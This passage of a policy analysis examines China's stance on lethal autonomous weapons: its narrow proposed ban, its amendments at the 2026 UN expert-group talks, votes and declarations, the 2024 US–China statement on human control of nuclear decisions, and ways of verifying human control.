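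China almost certainly intends something closer to the more permissive version. In the same paper, it argues that general prohibitions may undermine countries' legitimate defence, and it wants countries to decide on their own measures "based on their own national situation". For weapons outside the proposed ban, it proposes exchanges of practice, case studies and workshops instead of common rules.

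China's framework expressly requires weapons in its acceptable tier to distinguish civilians from combatants, so the Lieber Institute article goes a little too far when it suggests that a weapon could fail to do this and still count as compliant. However, the country that built the weapon would decide whether it met the requirement, which is close to the system of national reviews that China criticised in 2016.

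### The PLA's broader definition

The PLA's 2011 dictionary defines an "artificial intelligence weapon", a much broader category than the one China has proposed to ban. Such a weapon only has to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically, and it doesn't have to learn after launch. According to Kania's translation of the definition, it often combines systems for collecting information, storing knowledge, assisting decisions and carrying out missions.

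Kania points out that the diplomats' definition of LAWS is much more stringent than the PLA's definition of AI weapons. The two hardly overlap. The diplomats' definition covers only weapons that kill regardless of target, so the ban would exclude almost any weapon that successfully distinguishes enemy targets, as the PLA's dictionary describes. If the loitering munition used AI to recognize radars, it would meet the PLA's definition of an AI weapon but not the diplomats' definition of an unacceptable one.

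The difference between the dictionary and the diplomats' list does not prove bad faith, because a dictionary for officers has to cover equipment they may one day operate, while a treaty needs to cover only what states want to forbid. The dictionary is also seven years older than the list. Still, China's proposals in Geneva may not apply to everything that PLA writers call an intelligent weapon.

### Why the ban is so narrow

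Kania describes China's position as "strategic ambiguity" and says China wants credit for supporting a ban while keeping its options open. She connects this with the PLA's idea of legal warfare, which means using law to constrain or discredit an opponent while accepting little constraint oneself. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) also identifies a strategic use of ambiguity, but as a way to balance international cooperation with national security. It bases this on China's domestic debate on military AI, where it also finds an insistence on human control led by the Party.

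The proposal's list of weapons to ban is fairly specific, and it protects the PLA's options by being narrow. The ambiguity is mostly in the rules for all other weapons, where China hasn't defined "human control" or said who would check it. Kania's account includes some evidence against a purely cynical reading of the proposal, since China after Mao sometimes accepted arms-control commitments that constrained it. Its record on cyber issues was more mixed, and it reportedly rejected the final report of a UN group on information security in 2017.

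China may have proposed this ban because it covers weapons that nobody wants. A commander has no use for a machine that may attack his own troops, and a Party that worries about disloyal officers would not want one that nobody could switch off. Bode and colleagues say China's definition sets "an extremely high threshold" for regulation and leaves out troublesome weapons with less autonomy. If the ban doesn't require China to give up anything it wants, other countries can learn very little from China's support about how it would behave under a treaty that did.

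A ban that requires governments to give up little can still be worth having, because they find it easier to give up weapons before their armies depend on them. The blinding-laser protocol came about this way, but it covered a weapon that engineers could build and some armies might have wanted. It is harder to name an army that would want a weapon with all five characteristics in China's proposal.

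Chinese diplomats reject the idea that their definition is narrow. Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023). The delegates thought that rapid technical progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. If they are right, China was trying to ban a weapon that the United States might later build.

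This agrees with Bode and colleagues, who think Chinese officials worry less about robots escaping human control than about a technologically superior country using autonomous weapons to start wars or pursue hegemony. Many Chinese analysts had watched the United States defeat Iraq quickly in 1991 and later use drones across the Middle East. They saw it as the leader in military AI and robotics, so a ban could hold back an adversary that was ahead.

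The delegates' forecast explains why China would include autonomy and evolution in its definition, but not why the definition also requires indiscriminate killing. Better technology should make weapons more discriminating, and the United States has no more use for an indiscriminate weapon than China does. If Chinese diplomats mainly feared advanced American weapons, they chose a definition that would not cover most of them. Perhaps they assumed, as in 2016, that machines without human oversight would never reliably tell soldiers from civilians, so the requirement would exempt few autonomous weapons from the ban. That assumption becomes less plausible as image recognition improves.

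Qiao-Franco and Bode offer a different explanation, in which China has no single settled view. They trace its position to competing practices in the economy, science and technology, defence, and diplomacy. People working in these areas develop different ideas of how much autonomy is appropriate and what human control requires, and these ideas influence the official position in conflicting ways. As a result, China has repeatedly supported a ban while defining LAWS in a way that protects the uses of AI it regards as beneficial.

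The texts contain signs of these competing interests. In the 2018 paper, China expresses concern for both AI development and preventing indiscriminate killing. In the 2022 paper, it describes LAWS as both a tool of national security and a humanitarian concern, and defends countries' right to use the underlying technology peacefully.

This explanation also better fits the events of April 2018, when China left its earlier support for a treaty out of its position paper and then, within days, called for one. A government carefully planning to be ambiguous could have managed the sequence more smoothly. Still, the delegation may have saved its offer for the last day to attract attention, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say which happened.

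The explanations are partly compatible. Diplomats may sincerely fear American weapons while the PLA agrees to their proposal only because doing so requires it to give up nothing. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If China was mainly trying to restrain the United States, it should have pressed for negotiations as American military AI advanced. Bode and colleagues, who attended GGE meetings, saw no clear urgency from the Chinese delegation and thought its position had become more ambivalent. They also found no published Chinese law or other measure banning the development of autonomous weapons, although China could forbid its own forces to build weapons with all five characteristics without waiting for other countries.

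## China in the United Nations talks, 2023 to 2026

From 2024 China had to respond clause by clause to a draft written by others. This was a harder test of how much human control it would accept than its own papers, where it could choose which questions to answer.

### The rolling text

In 2023 the members of the CCW gave the GGE a three-year mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could become a binding protocol or a political declaration, so delegates could negotiate the content of the rules without agreeing on whether they should be binding.

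The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected the possible elements in a "rolling text", which he revised between meetings. It followed the two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the March session's opening, he put it forward on the understanding that "nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". There was therefore a real danger that governments would reopen clauses as late as the last night. At the close of the March session, in another United Nations (2026) transcript, Pakistan's delegate recalled that the 2023 talks had ended at one or two in the morning with exhausted delegates deleting almost everything from the report.

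China spoke on both the definition and human control at the final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts, and the Chinese delegate seems to have spoken mostly through an interpreter, so individual words may not be reliable, but the substance of China's requests is clear enough.

### Which weapons the rules would cover

Paragraph 25 of the draft described an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. This definition is far broader than China's list of five characteristics, because a weapon doesn't have to kill indiscriminately or learn new behaviour to qualify. It would cover a loitering munition that keeps searching for radars after being jammed.

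China nevertheless accepted the general structure of the paragraph, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 31 August. This was a limited concession. Pakistan pointed out that morning that the paragraph prohibits nothing and only sets the scope of the discussion, and China had already agreed in 2022 that states should regulate autonomous weapons that fall outside its proposed ban. Still, China did not insist on its own definition, as a government that wanted to obstruct the talks could have done.

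China asked for changes to the draft, all of which would have narrowed its scope. It first wanted to delete a sentence saying that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has only programmed a set of potential targets or their characteristics. If an officer programs a drone to attack anything that looks like a tank, for example, the drone still selects which tank to hit, and when. China called the sentence vague and feared that it would cover missiles that people do control. But the next sentence of the draft already excluded weapons whose specific target a person had chosen, which would exclude most missiles. Without the sentence China wanted to delete, a government could argue that programming the drone to attack tanks was enough human involvement to exempt it from the rules. Pakistan described a munition sent against a category of objects, over a wide area and a long period, as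 the "paradigm case" of what the talks were about.

China also wanted the text to say that these weapons are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. Russia had asked for something similar, and India and Israel also preferred wording based on design. Norway's delegate replied that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect, which users then put to different purposes, and that an intention to kill is hard to prove. For example, the maker of the radar-hunting munition could truthfully say it designed the weapon to destroy radars, although the explosion would also kill the radar's crew.

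The third dispute was about timing. Brazil worried about munitions that can circle for hours or days looking for a target that somebody chose before launch, because the surroundings may change in the meantime. The chair responded with wording under which a weapon would fall outside the definition only if people had determined both its specific target and "the moment of engagement". China objected the next morning, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of 1 September. Its delegate said that armies have used passively activated weapons since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know in advance when they will go off. He presumably meant mines. On this argument, the new wording would cover many weapons that aren't autonomous.

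This is a fair objection, and Israel, Japan and Singapore also disliked the phrase. China proposed instead that the moment of engagement "may also be taken into account depending on operational context". This wording would have solved the problem with mines but left Brazil's problem to each army's discretion.

China lost the argument over whether the definition should depend on what a weapon was designed to do. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair stated for the record, a few hours before the group was due to adopt its report, that the definition depends on what a weapon can do and not on its intended purpose. The group had considered proposals to define the weapons by purpose and had not adopted them. The chair also confirmed that the definition still covers a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, so the sentence China wanted to delete stayed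 in. China could have blocked the report over either point.

### Human control as a phrase and as a list of measures

The draft's paragraphs on human control were more disputed, starting with their word order. The chair had proposed changing the earlier text's "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment", which Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom preferred. Israel feared that the earlier wording suggested continuous human control of a weapon in operation. Because the new wording attached "human" only to judgment, Pakistan feared it suggested that a machine might control itself.

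China sided with Pakistan. Its delegate said that human control should be a core element of the provision and that judgment is part of control (United Nations, 2026, transcript for the afternoon of 1 September). He supported returning to the original phrase, as did African states and Mexico. Several American allies were trying to soften the phrase, so this exchange counts against the view that China resists the very idea of human control.

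China also wanted to keep a sentence saying that human control need not be constant. This position isn't suspicious in itself, because Norway, which wanted strong rules, also accepted it, and an air-defence battery could hardly work under constant human control.

The list of practical measures that followed gives a different impression. China and the United States both proposed changes to it that afternoon.

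| Measure in the draft | China's response | American response |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | Accept "responsible" reluctantly; cut the detail that follows | Keep the chain of command; assess the expected effects, including civilian deaths |
| Limits on target types, scale, duration and area | Mention only target types | Keep all four among the measures that limit civilian harm |
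| No substantial change to the mission unless a human makes or authorizes it | Concerned that this could require constant control | Problematic, both practically and legally |
| Ability to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner | Build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed" | Deactivate it, where feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose |

The American delegation also proposed a measure under which people would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement where feasible and required by the law of armed conflict.

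The second row, on the time and area of an attack, matters most. The Pentagon's directive limits both, and China objected to naming either in the text. It argued that a weapon is used lawfully if its user respects distinction and precaution, and that different battles call for different measures. But knowing the type of target is not enough to judge the danger to civilians. A drone that attacks only radars might search a military airfield for ten minutes or a whole province for two days. The search of the province is much more likely to come across a civilian airport's radar.

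The limits were not strict either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. It required only that users *can* limit them. The ICRC called the measures a minimum baseline. The American delegate thought "can" was too weak, because the law requires people to limit a weapon's effects where necessary, not just to be able to.

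China's delegate read out only one of its amendments in English, the one on deactivation: "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed". In its papers of 2021 and 2022, China had referred to humans suspending a weapon at any time. The 2026 amendment doesn't mention humans or timing, so a munition that destroys itself after six hours would comply even if nobody could stop it before then. The delegate explained that some small autonomous weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. This is one of the few official Chinese remarks on the effect of a lost radio link, but he didn't say whether he was describing Chinese weapons or whether larger ones behave the same way.

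China's worry about changes to the mission also seems inconsistent with its own proposals. Since 2018 it has wanted to single out weapons that evolve beyond human expectations, and a rule against a weapon changing its own mission is an obvious way to prevent some of that. The delegate's sentence is unclear in interpretation, but the delegate seems to have feared that the clause would rule out authorization given in advance. If so, a clarification would have been enough. Turkey gave its own on the last day, stating that the clause does not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a human has already authorized.

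China argued that how states understand their legal obligations is an internal affair, for which there can be no uniform standard. In 2016, however, it had complained that national legal reviews of weapons could not solve the problem because they vary from state to state.

Other countries also wanted looser measures. Israel asked the group to present the whole list as optional tools, and Australia and Canada did not regard every measure as an obligation in all circumstances. China's amendments do not formally withdraw its earlier papers, but they are a better guide to what it would accept than a general statement that weapons must remain under human control, because they concern clauses that might one day apply to the PLA. China consistently asked for fewer specifics in those clauses. It was less strict than the United States about limits on time and area, though stricter than several Western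 governments about the phrase "human control".

### What China accepted

China didn't get its way on the human assessment of legal obligations. When the chair presented his revised draft on 3 September, he said that he had split the measure on the chain of command in two but kept the second half, which many delegations considered essential (United Nations, 2026). During the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that the elements worth keeping included a responsible chain of command that lets a human assess compliance with the law. The word order that China opposed probably survived too, since on the last day Turkey's delegate mentioned the text's references to "control and human judgment".

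According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair later told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128. China, Russia and the United States could each have blocked the report.

The draft's prohibitions were also wider than those China had proposed. According to Nigeria's summary, the June version would prohibit weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit, and weapons that cannot otherwise comply with IHL. A weapon with any one of these faults would be prohibited, whereas China's ban covers only weapons with all five of its listed characteristics. China's ban would not cover a self-learning swarm that attacks only military vehicles, but the June text probably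 would if nobody could predict what the swarm might learn to do.

It is unclear how much China conceded by joining the consensus. The report contains elements of a possible instrument but is not itself an instrument. Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations, and the chair had said throughout the week that nobody was drafting a treaty. Much of the prohibited category is already illegal. China can still try to change the text it agreed to, or withdraw its support.

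### "When the conditions are mature"

In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that China supports negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". The ministry said states should first reach consensus on working characterizations of the weapons and on the scope of the regulation. A Chinese statement from 2024 used almost the same wording, with "ripe" in place of "mature".

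These are sensible things to settle before writing a treaty, but the GGE works by consensus, so China can prevent them from being settled. Its support for a treaty therefore commits it to little, because that support depends on everybody first agreeing on the definition.

The September report makes the formula harder to use as an excuse, because states now have a working characterization that China accepted and a list of prohibitions and regulations that partly settles the scope. China could reply that the definition remains unsettled because paragraph 25 is expressly open to later modification. Both readings are defensible. On 31 August, 39 parties to the treaty, speaking through Brazil, had already said the text was a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument. China, Russia and the United States were not among them.

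In a March 2026 Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako considered China's position comfortable and nearly risk-free. It lets Beijing voice humanitarian principles while keeping room for autonomous weapons that a person merely supervises. He expected Chinese delegates to repeat familiar themes for the rest of the year, and the talks to produce small changes to the text, including modest concessions on the terms used for human judgment.

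Mako predicted the argument over "control and human judgment" almost exactly, and China's requests did protect room for supervised weapons. He also thought that China's insistence on five cumulative characteristics helped to keep governments apart, which fits the final session less well. In the exchanges on the definition and on human control, the Chinese delegate did not bring up the list. He argued about the proposed wording, offered compromises, and gave way on "responsible". That may only mean that China saw little danger in a non-binding text, but a delegation that wanted the talks to fail would not have behaved this way.

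China has never opposed a treaty outright. Turkey did so on the last day, when it said that the group's work should neither lead to a binding instrument nor serve as the basis for one.

### Votes and declarations elsewhere

China regards the CCW as the most appropriate forum for these talks and helps pay for delegates from countries outside the treaty to attend. The forum also suits China because a majority there cannot outvote it. The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023. Every state there has one vote and none has a veto, though the resolutions aren't binding.

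A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), produces declarations that governments can choose to join. The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, South Korea the second in 2024 and Spain the third in 2026. The table lists the three summit declarations alongside two of the Assembly's votes and the GGE's report.

| Text | China | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
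| REAIM call to action, February 2023 | Joined | Joined | Did not join |
| General Assembly resolution, December 2023 | Abstained | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint for action, September 2024 | Did not join | Joined | Did not join |
| First Committee resolution, November 2025 | Abstained | No | No |
| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | Did not join | Did not join | Did not join |
| GGE report, September 2026 | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |

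The 2025 resolution called for states to complete the elements of an instrument, and 156 states voted for it. China's two abstentions fit its formula. Voting yes might have implied that conditions were nearly mature or that the General Assembly was a suitable place to press the matter, while voting no would have put China openly against a treaty it says it eventually wants. This explanation is a guess about China's motives, but it fits the abstentions better than either enthusiasm or hostility would.

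The United States changed its position more than China did. It supported the General Assembly's resolution in 2023 but opposed one in 2025, and it joined the first two REAIM declarations but not the third. These votes alone would suggest that the United States was more willing than China to accept international rules in 2023, and that China was slightly more willing by the end of 2025.

The summits are the weaker evidence because their declarations are voluntary. A government may decline to join one because it dislikes the host's allies or wants the talks held elsewhere. China joined the first declaration but not the next two, so a fixed objection to signing such declarations can't explain its absence. Still, China turned down two chances to endorse general principles for military AI while its spokesmen were presenting it as the careful power.

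In October 2026, 163 states supported a further General Assembly resolution, seven more than had voted for the previous year's text in committee.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The Group of Governmental Experts' report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva in November 2026. The chair's draft had recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference gave states two more years to develop an instrument and left the instrument's legal form open. The United States had proposed a five-year, non-binding process, and Russia raised procedural objections.

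Because the conference decides by consensus, China must at least have allowed this outcome. It was easy for China to accept, because an instrument whose legal form is undecided could still become the binding treaty that China says it supports, and nobody has to declare the conditions for a treaty mature before late 2028. The American proposal would have fitted China's stated position less well, since a process that is non-binding from the start would exclude a treaty even if the conditions matured.

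If the United States keeps resisting a binding instrument, China can call for one with little risk, much as it could in 2018. Its response to the measures on duration, area and deactivation will be better evidence of its position, because it tried to loosen those clauses in September and they would constrain how the PLA uses its drones.

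## The 2024 US–China statement on nuclear decisions, and what further agreements could be checked

Two governments can reach an agreement without the consensus of every country at the Geneva talks. On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

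### How the two governments got there

The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise in 2022, when they told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use (quoted in Yuan 2026, *China and AI-Military Integration*). In May 2024 Paul Dean, an American arms-control official, publicly urged China and Russia to match the promise. The American and Chinese governments also held talks on AI in Geneva that month.

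China did not agree until November 2024, and its reluctance probably had more to do with nuclear diplomacy than with AI. It has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). It held a round of arms-control talks with the United States in November 2023 but declined to follow up, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Beijing could accept a statement about who makes a decision without abandoning its objection to arms control, because the statement did not require it to disclose how many weapons it has or give any up.

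The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that Biden and Xi agreed on the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for careful thought about the risks and for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear decisions, according to a Reuters report in Dawn.

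Each side may have supplied one of these sentences. The nuclear sentence resembles the promise Washington had been asking China to match, and "prudent and responsible" is the attitude Xi had asked of major powers a year earlier in his Global AI Governance Initiative. The two governments published separate accounts of their conversation and did not sign an agreement, and neither account is legally binding.

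### What the wording covers

The sentence on nuclear weapons doesn't mention AI, although the sentences on either side of it do. Read literally, it rules out any machine that decides on a launch, including a simple one that automatically fires missiles when it detects nuclear explosions on home soil. But a leader's decision is only one step in using a nuclear weapon, and the three Western powers' wording covers more of the other steps.

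| Step | Example of AI's role | US–China wording, 2024 | American, British and French wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Software reports incoming missiles | Not covered | People must stay involved, if the step is critical |
| Advice | A model ranks the leader's options | Not covered | People must stay involved, if the step is critical |
| Decision | A program orders a launch | Ruled out | Ruled out |
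| Execution | Computers pass on the order and assign targets | Unclear | People must stay involved, if the step is critical |

Neither version bans AI from warning systems, but warnings can largely determine what a leader decides. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. If a modern system reported a more plausible attack with high confidence, and nobody like Petrov checked the warning before it reached the leader, the decision would still be made by a human. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to China. If detection and briefings took twenty minutes, the leader would have ten minutes to judge whether the warning was real.

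This omission matters particularly for China, which has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. If its leaders keep that pledge, they will face the decision only after an attack or a warning of one, so they may depend heavily on whatever they use to confirm that an attack is real.

The statement also leaves out conventional weapons, some of which could start a nuclear war. Yuan describes entanglement, in which a country keeps nuclear and conventional missiles at the same sites, builds missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, or controls both kinds through the same command network. An autonomous American drone hunting for conventional launchers might destroy a nuclear one. Chinese leaders could take this for the start of an attack on their nuclear forces and feel pressure to use them before losing them. Both governments would still have kept the promise they made in Lima, even though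 a machine chose the target.

### Chinese views on AI in nuclear command

According to Yuan, Chinese analysts of nuclear command trust AI relatively little and want people to remain central. They fear that AI would leave leaders too little time to think. Like other Chinese defence researchers, they also worry about unexplained errors and deceptive data. For example, an opponent might change the appearance of its mobile launchers to fool surveillance systems. The analysts also note that neither side can predict what the other's AI will recommend in a crisis.

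Much of their concern, however, is about American AI. China relies on hiding some of its missiles on mobile launchers and submarines so that enough would survive an attack to strike back. If AI helped the United States find those missiles, conventional weapons could destroy many, and improved missile defences might stop some of the rest. Human control would not solve this problem, because an American targeting system that waited for a general's approval before every strike would threaten China's missiles about as much as one that didn't. When Chinese officials raise the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons, they may therefore be asking for limits on American surveillance and missile defence, while American officials expect to discuss who gives the launch order.

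According to Yuan, these analysts are somewhat confident that the nuclear balance will hold, because states can harden, hide and duplicate their forces. They also see no clear sign that nuclear-armed states intend to put AI or autonomy into the weapons themselves. Yet Yuan writes that the major nuclear powers are pursuing AI for their command systems, each assuming that the others are too. These two claims are compatible, because software that sorts satellite images for an early-warning centre is part of a command system but not of a missile.

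Little public information exists on how far China itself has brought AI into nuclear command, and published Chinese work mainly discusses American and Russian programmes. Low trust among analysts is therefore weak evidence of what China's missile force has installed. The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control repeats that people must control all relevant weapons, and gives the purpose as preventing "unauthorized actions". That sounds more like a concern about disobedience than about unreliable software. The Party insists on controlling its missiles, so it would have good reason to keep people in charge of launch decisions regardless of what it told Biden.

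### From Lima to Shenzhen

The 2024 commitment remained in place after Biden left office, but neither government has publicly explained how it carries out the commitment. As of May 2026, when Yuan was writing, the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes had not issued a joint version of it.

AI came up again that September, when Xi visited Washington. According to China's account, as reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Donald Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The governments then announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, but neither quoted passage defines an incident or mentions the armed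 forces.

The announcements differ on a small point, the name of the technology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text, published a day after the American one, calls it AI. Readers of later announcements evidently cannot rely on one government's account of an agreement to learn what the other thinks it accepted.

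That caution applies to the understanding that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on television the next day that the leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). So far the evidence for the understanding is his account. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

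If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement because it extends beyond nuclear weapons. It is also weaker, because it requires humans to be "involved" rather than in "control", and the word "major" excludes an unknown number of smaller attacks. Bessent also described it as a rule that nobody should launch a major operation without a human being involved. An admiral who ordered five hundred autonomous drones into the Taiwan Strait would satisfy that rule even if the drones then chose every target.

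Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks that day, but Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that they set no date, venue or agenda. The Arms Control Association saw a more hopeful sign in Xi's published remarks, which did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms-control talks. This one omission doesn't mean China has dropped the condition, but nuclear talks would be a natural place to ask what "human control" covers.

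### Why outsiders can't see human control

Governments have long experience of checking compliance with missile limits. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired on 5 February 2026. While it was fully operating, each side told the other how many missiles and bombers it kept at each base, and inspectors could make up to eighteen short-notice visits a year to check these declarations. Each side also used satellites to monitor the other between visits. Cheating would have required building, moving and hiding large objects, which takes months or years, so the other side had a fair chance of noticing in time to react.

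Inspectors can't verify human control by counting or looking at weapons, because it depends on software and orders that can change without altering a weapon's appearance. Suppose American inspectors visited a Chinese base and examined a loitering munition that hunts for radars. Its software shows each target to an operator and waits for approval. The next morning, a technician could load a version that doesn't wait. The same software might even contain both modes already, as it does in missile-defence batteries that an operator can switch to automatic. Or the base could leave the software unchanged and order its operators to approve every target within two seconds.

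The inspectors could ask to read the software, but few armies would agree, since anyone who knows how a classifier recognizes radars can learn how to fool it. Even if an army agreed, the inspectors would need proof that the thousand munitions in the warehouse ran the copy they had read, and they couldn't tell from reading a neural network how it would behave in a new place. The findings of even a perfect inspection could be out of date within hours, because a country can change software or orders across a whole fleet that quickly.

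Intelligence agencies can gather some clues about whether humans control a weapon. If a drone receives no radio signals while it attacks, nobody is approving its targets. But a drone in regular contact with its base may be choosing its own targets and merely reporting them, and an army can behave differently in exercises it expects foreigners to watch. The United States is just as hard to check. Foreigners can at least read its directive on autonomous weapons, but they can't verify that units follow it.

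### Promises, legal reviews and shared words

The easiest next step would be a wider declaration. China and the United States could adopt the Western powers' formula, which would extend the Lima promise to warning and advice. Yuan recommends that all five recognized nuclear powers adopt the existing commitments, and experts from those countries have suggested a general declaration on keeping a human in the loop in nuclear command. The benefit would be mostly within each country, where officers and engineers could cite the promise when somebody proposed a risky system, and a leader who broke it would have to worry about leaks.

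Nobody could check such a declaration directly, and governments might offer it in place of something stricter. It would be more credible if each country published the rules that put it into effect. In December 2024, Congress made it US policy in its annual defence law that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. China could publish a similar rule without revealing how its command system works. A published rule wouldn't prove that the missile force obeyed it, but it would show that an institution with the power to give orders had adopted the promise.

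Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, already obliges a state that develops or acquires a new conventional weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. China is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of weapons. Governments could compare their reviews without a new treaty, for example by explaining who conducts them, what test data the lawyers see, and whether a software update triggers a new review.

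The article doesn't require countries to publish their findings. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, notes that China reveals very little about its reviews and that other major powers are also secretive about the autonomous weapons they are developing. Outsiders therefore depend mainly on each country's assessment of itself. Even an honest review would assess whether a weapon is lawful, not whether a person supervises it. A munition that attacked only warships in an otherwise empty stretch of ocean might pass even if nobody supervised it. Still, exchanging review procedures would give Chinese officials a reason to describe a process that outsiders know almost nothing about, and they would struggle to argue that a legal duty China accepted decades ago is too sensitive to discuss.

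Some of the preparation has taken place outside government. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have held regular discussions on AI and international security, where participants have worked on shared definitions. These could prevent serious confusion. If a Chinese officer used the new incident channel to report that a drone was no longer *kekong* (controllable), an American officer would need to know whether its radio had failed or its software was attacking the wrong ships, because the two problems call for different responses.

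The participants can't commit their governments, though, and the two sides could agree on what a term means and still disagree about the rules. China has already shown in Geneva that a precise definition can make a ban very narrow. Definitions are probably most useful for incidents and tests, because both sides want to understand the same event, and least useful for bans, because each side wants a definition that exempts its own weapons.

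### Exchanges on testing

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said nine days before the Shenzhen meeting that he expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced AI models before release and on keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He was talking about AI models in general, but armies could share similar practices for weapons.

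The two sides might start with how many tests a safety claim requires. Suppose engineers send a drone a stop command 100 times and it stops every time. A drone that ignored the command 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 100 trials, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is about 0.05. The engineers can therefore be only roughly 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and they would learn little about jamming or bad weather unless they tested under those conditions.

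The two militaries could discuss such testing methods without revealing how any particular weapon performs. Chinese engineers, who complain that their testing standards are immature, could benefit, and the United States would benefit if Chinese drones attacked fewer ships by mistake. The main objection is that better testing also produces better weapons, which American officials may not want to help China build. Neither side could confirm that the other had run the tests. They could invite observers to watch a drone lose its link and turn back, but this would show what the drone can do, not how a unit would set it up in wartime.

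### Rules for encounters

Unlike the other proposals, rules about behaviour at sea and in the air cover actions that the other side is there to observe. China and the United States already have such rules for encounters between crewed ships and aircraft, among a limited set of confidence-building measures they developed between 1998 and 2015. In 2021 two American specialists, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous craft, modelled on the one that the American and Soviet navies had used since 1972.

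In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it after five days of diplomacy. That drone was collecting ocean data, but an armed one that misclassified a Chinese ship's manoeuvre might fire on the ship. An agreement could require uncrewed craft to carry recognizable markings, keep a minimum distance from the other side's vessels, have an operator whom the other side can reach on a known frequency, and move away if they lose their link. Each navy would record encounters and complain about breaches, as navies already do for crewed ships.

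These rules would cover only peacetime. A drone could keep its distance for years and still be able to choose its own targets once a war starts. Some captains would probably harass a craft they knew had to give way. The agreement would also not address China's main objection, which is to the presence of American surveillance craft near its coast. The incident channel could help after a collision, but only if both sides answer calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

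Records could help establish whether a person or a machine chose the target of an attack. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed that armies store the video and operator commands from each attack and calculate a short digital fingerprint of the file. An army would keep the file secret but deposit the fingerprint with an international body. If another country later accused the army of letting a machine choose the target, it could disclose the file, and any later change to the file would show up as a mismatch with the deposited fingerprint. This method would not detect a record that was false from the start or an attack that the army never registered. Even an accurate record would show only that somebody pressed a button, and not whether they had thought about the decision.

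### Limits on visible features

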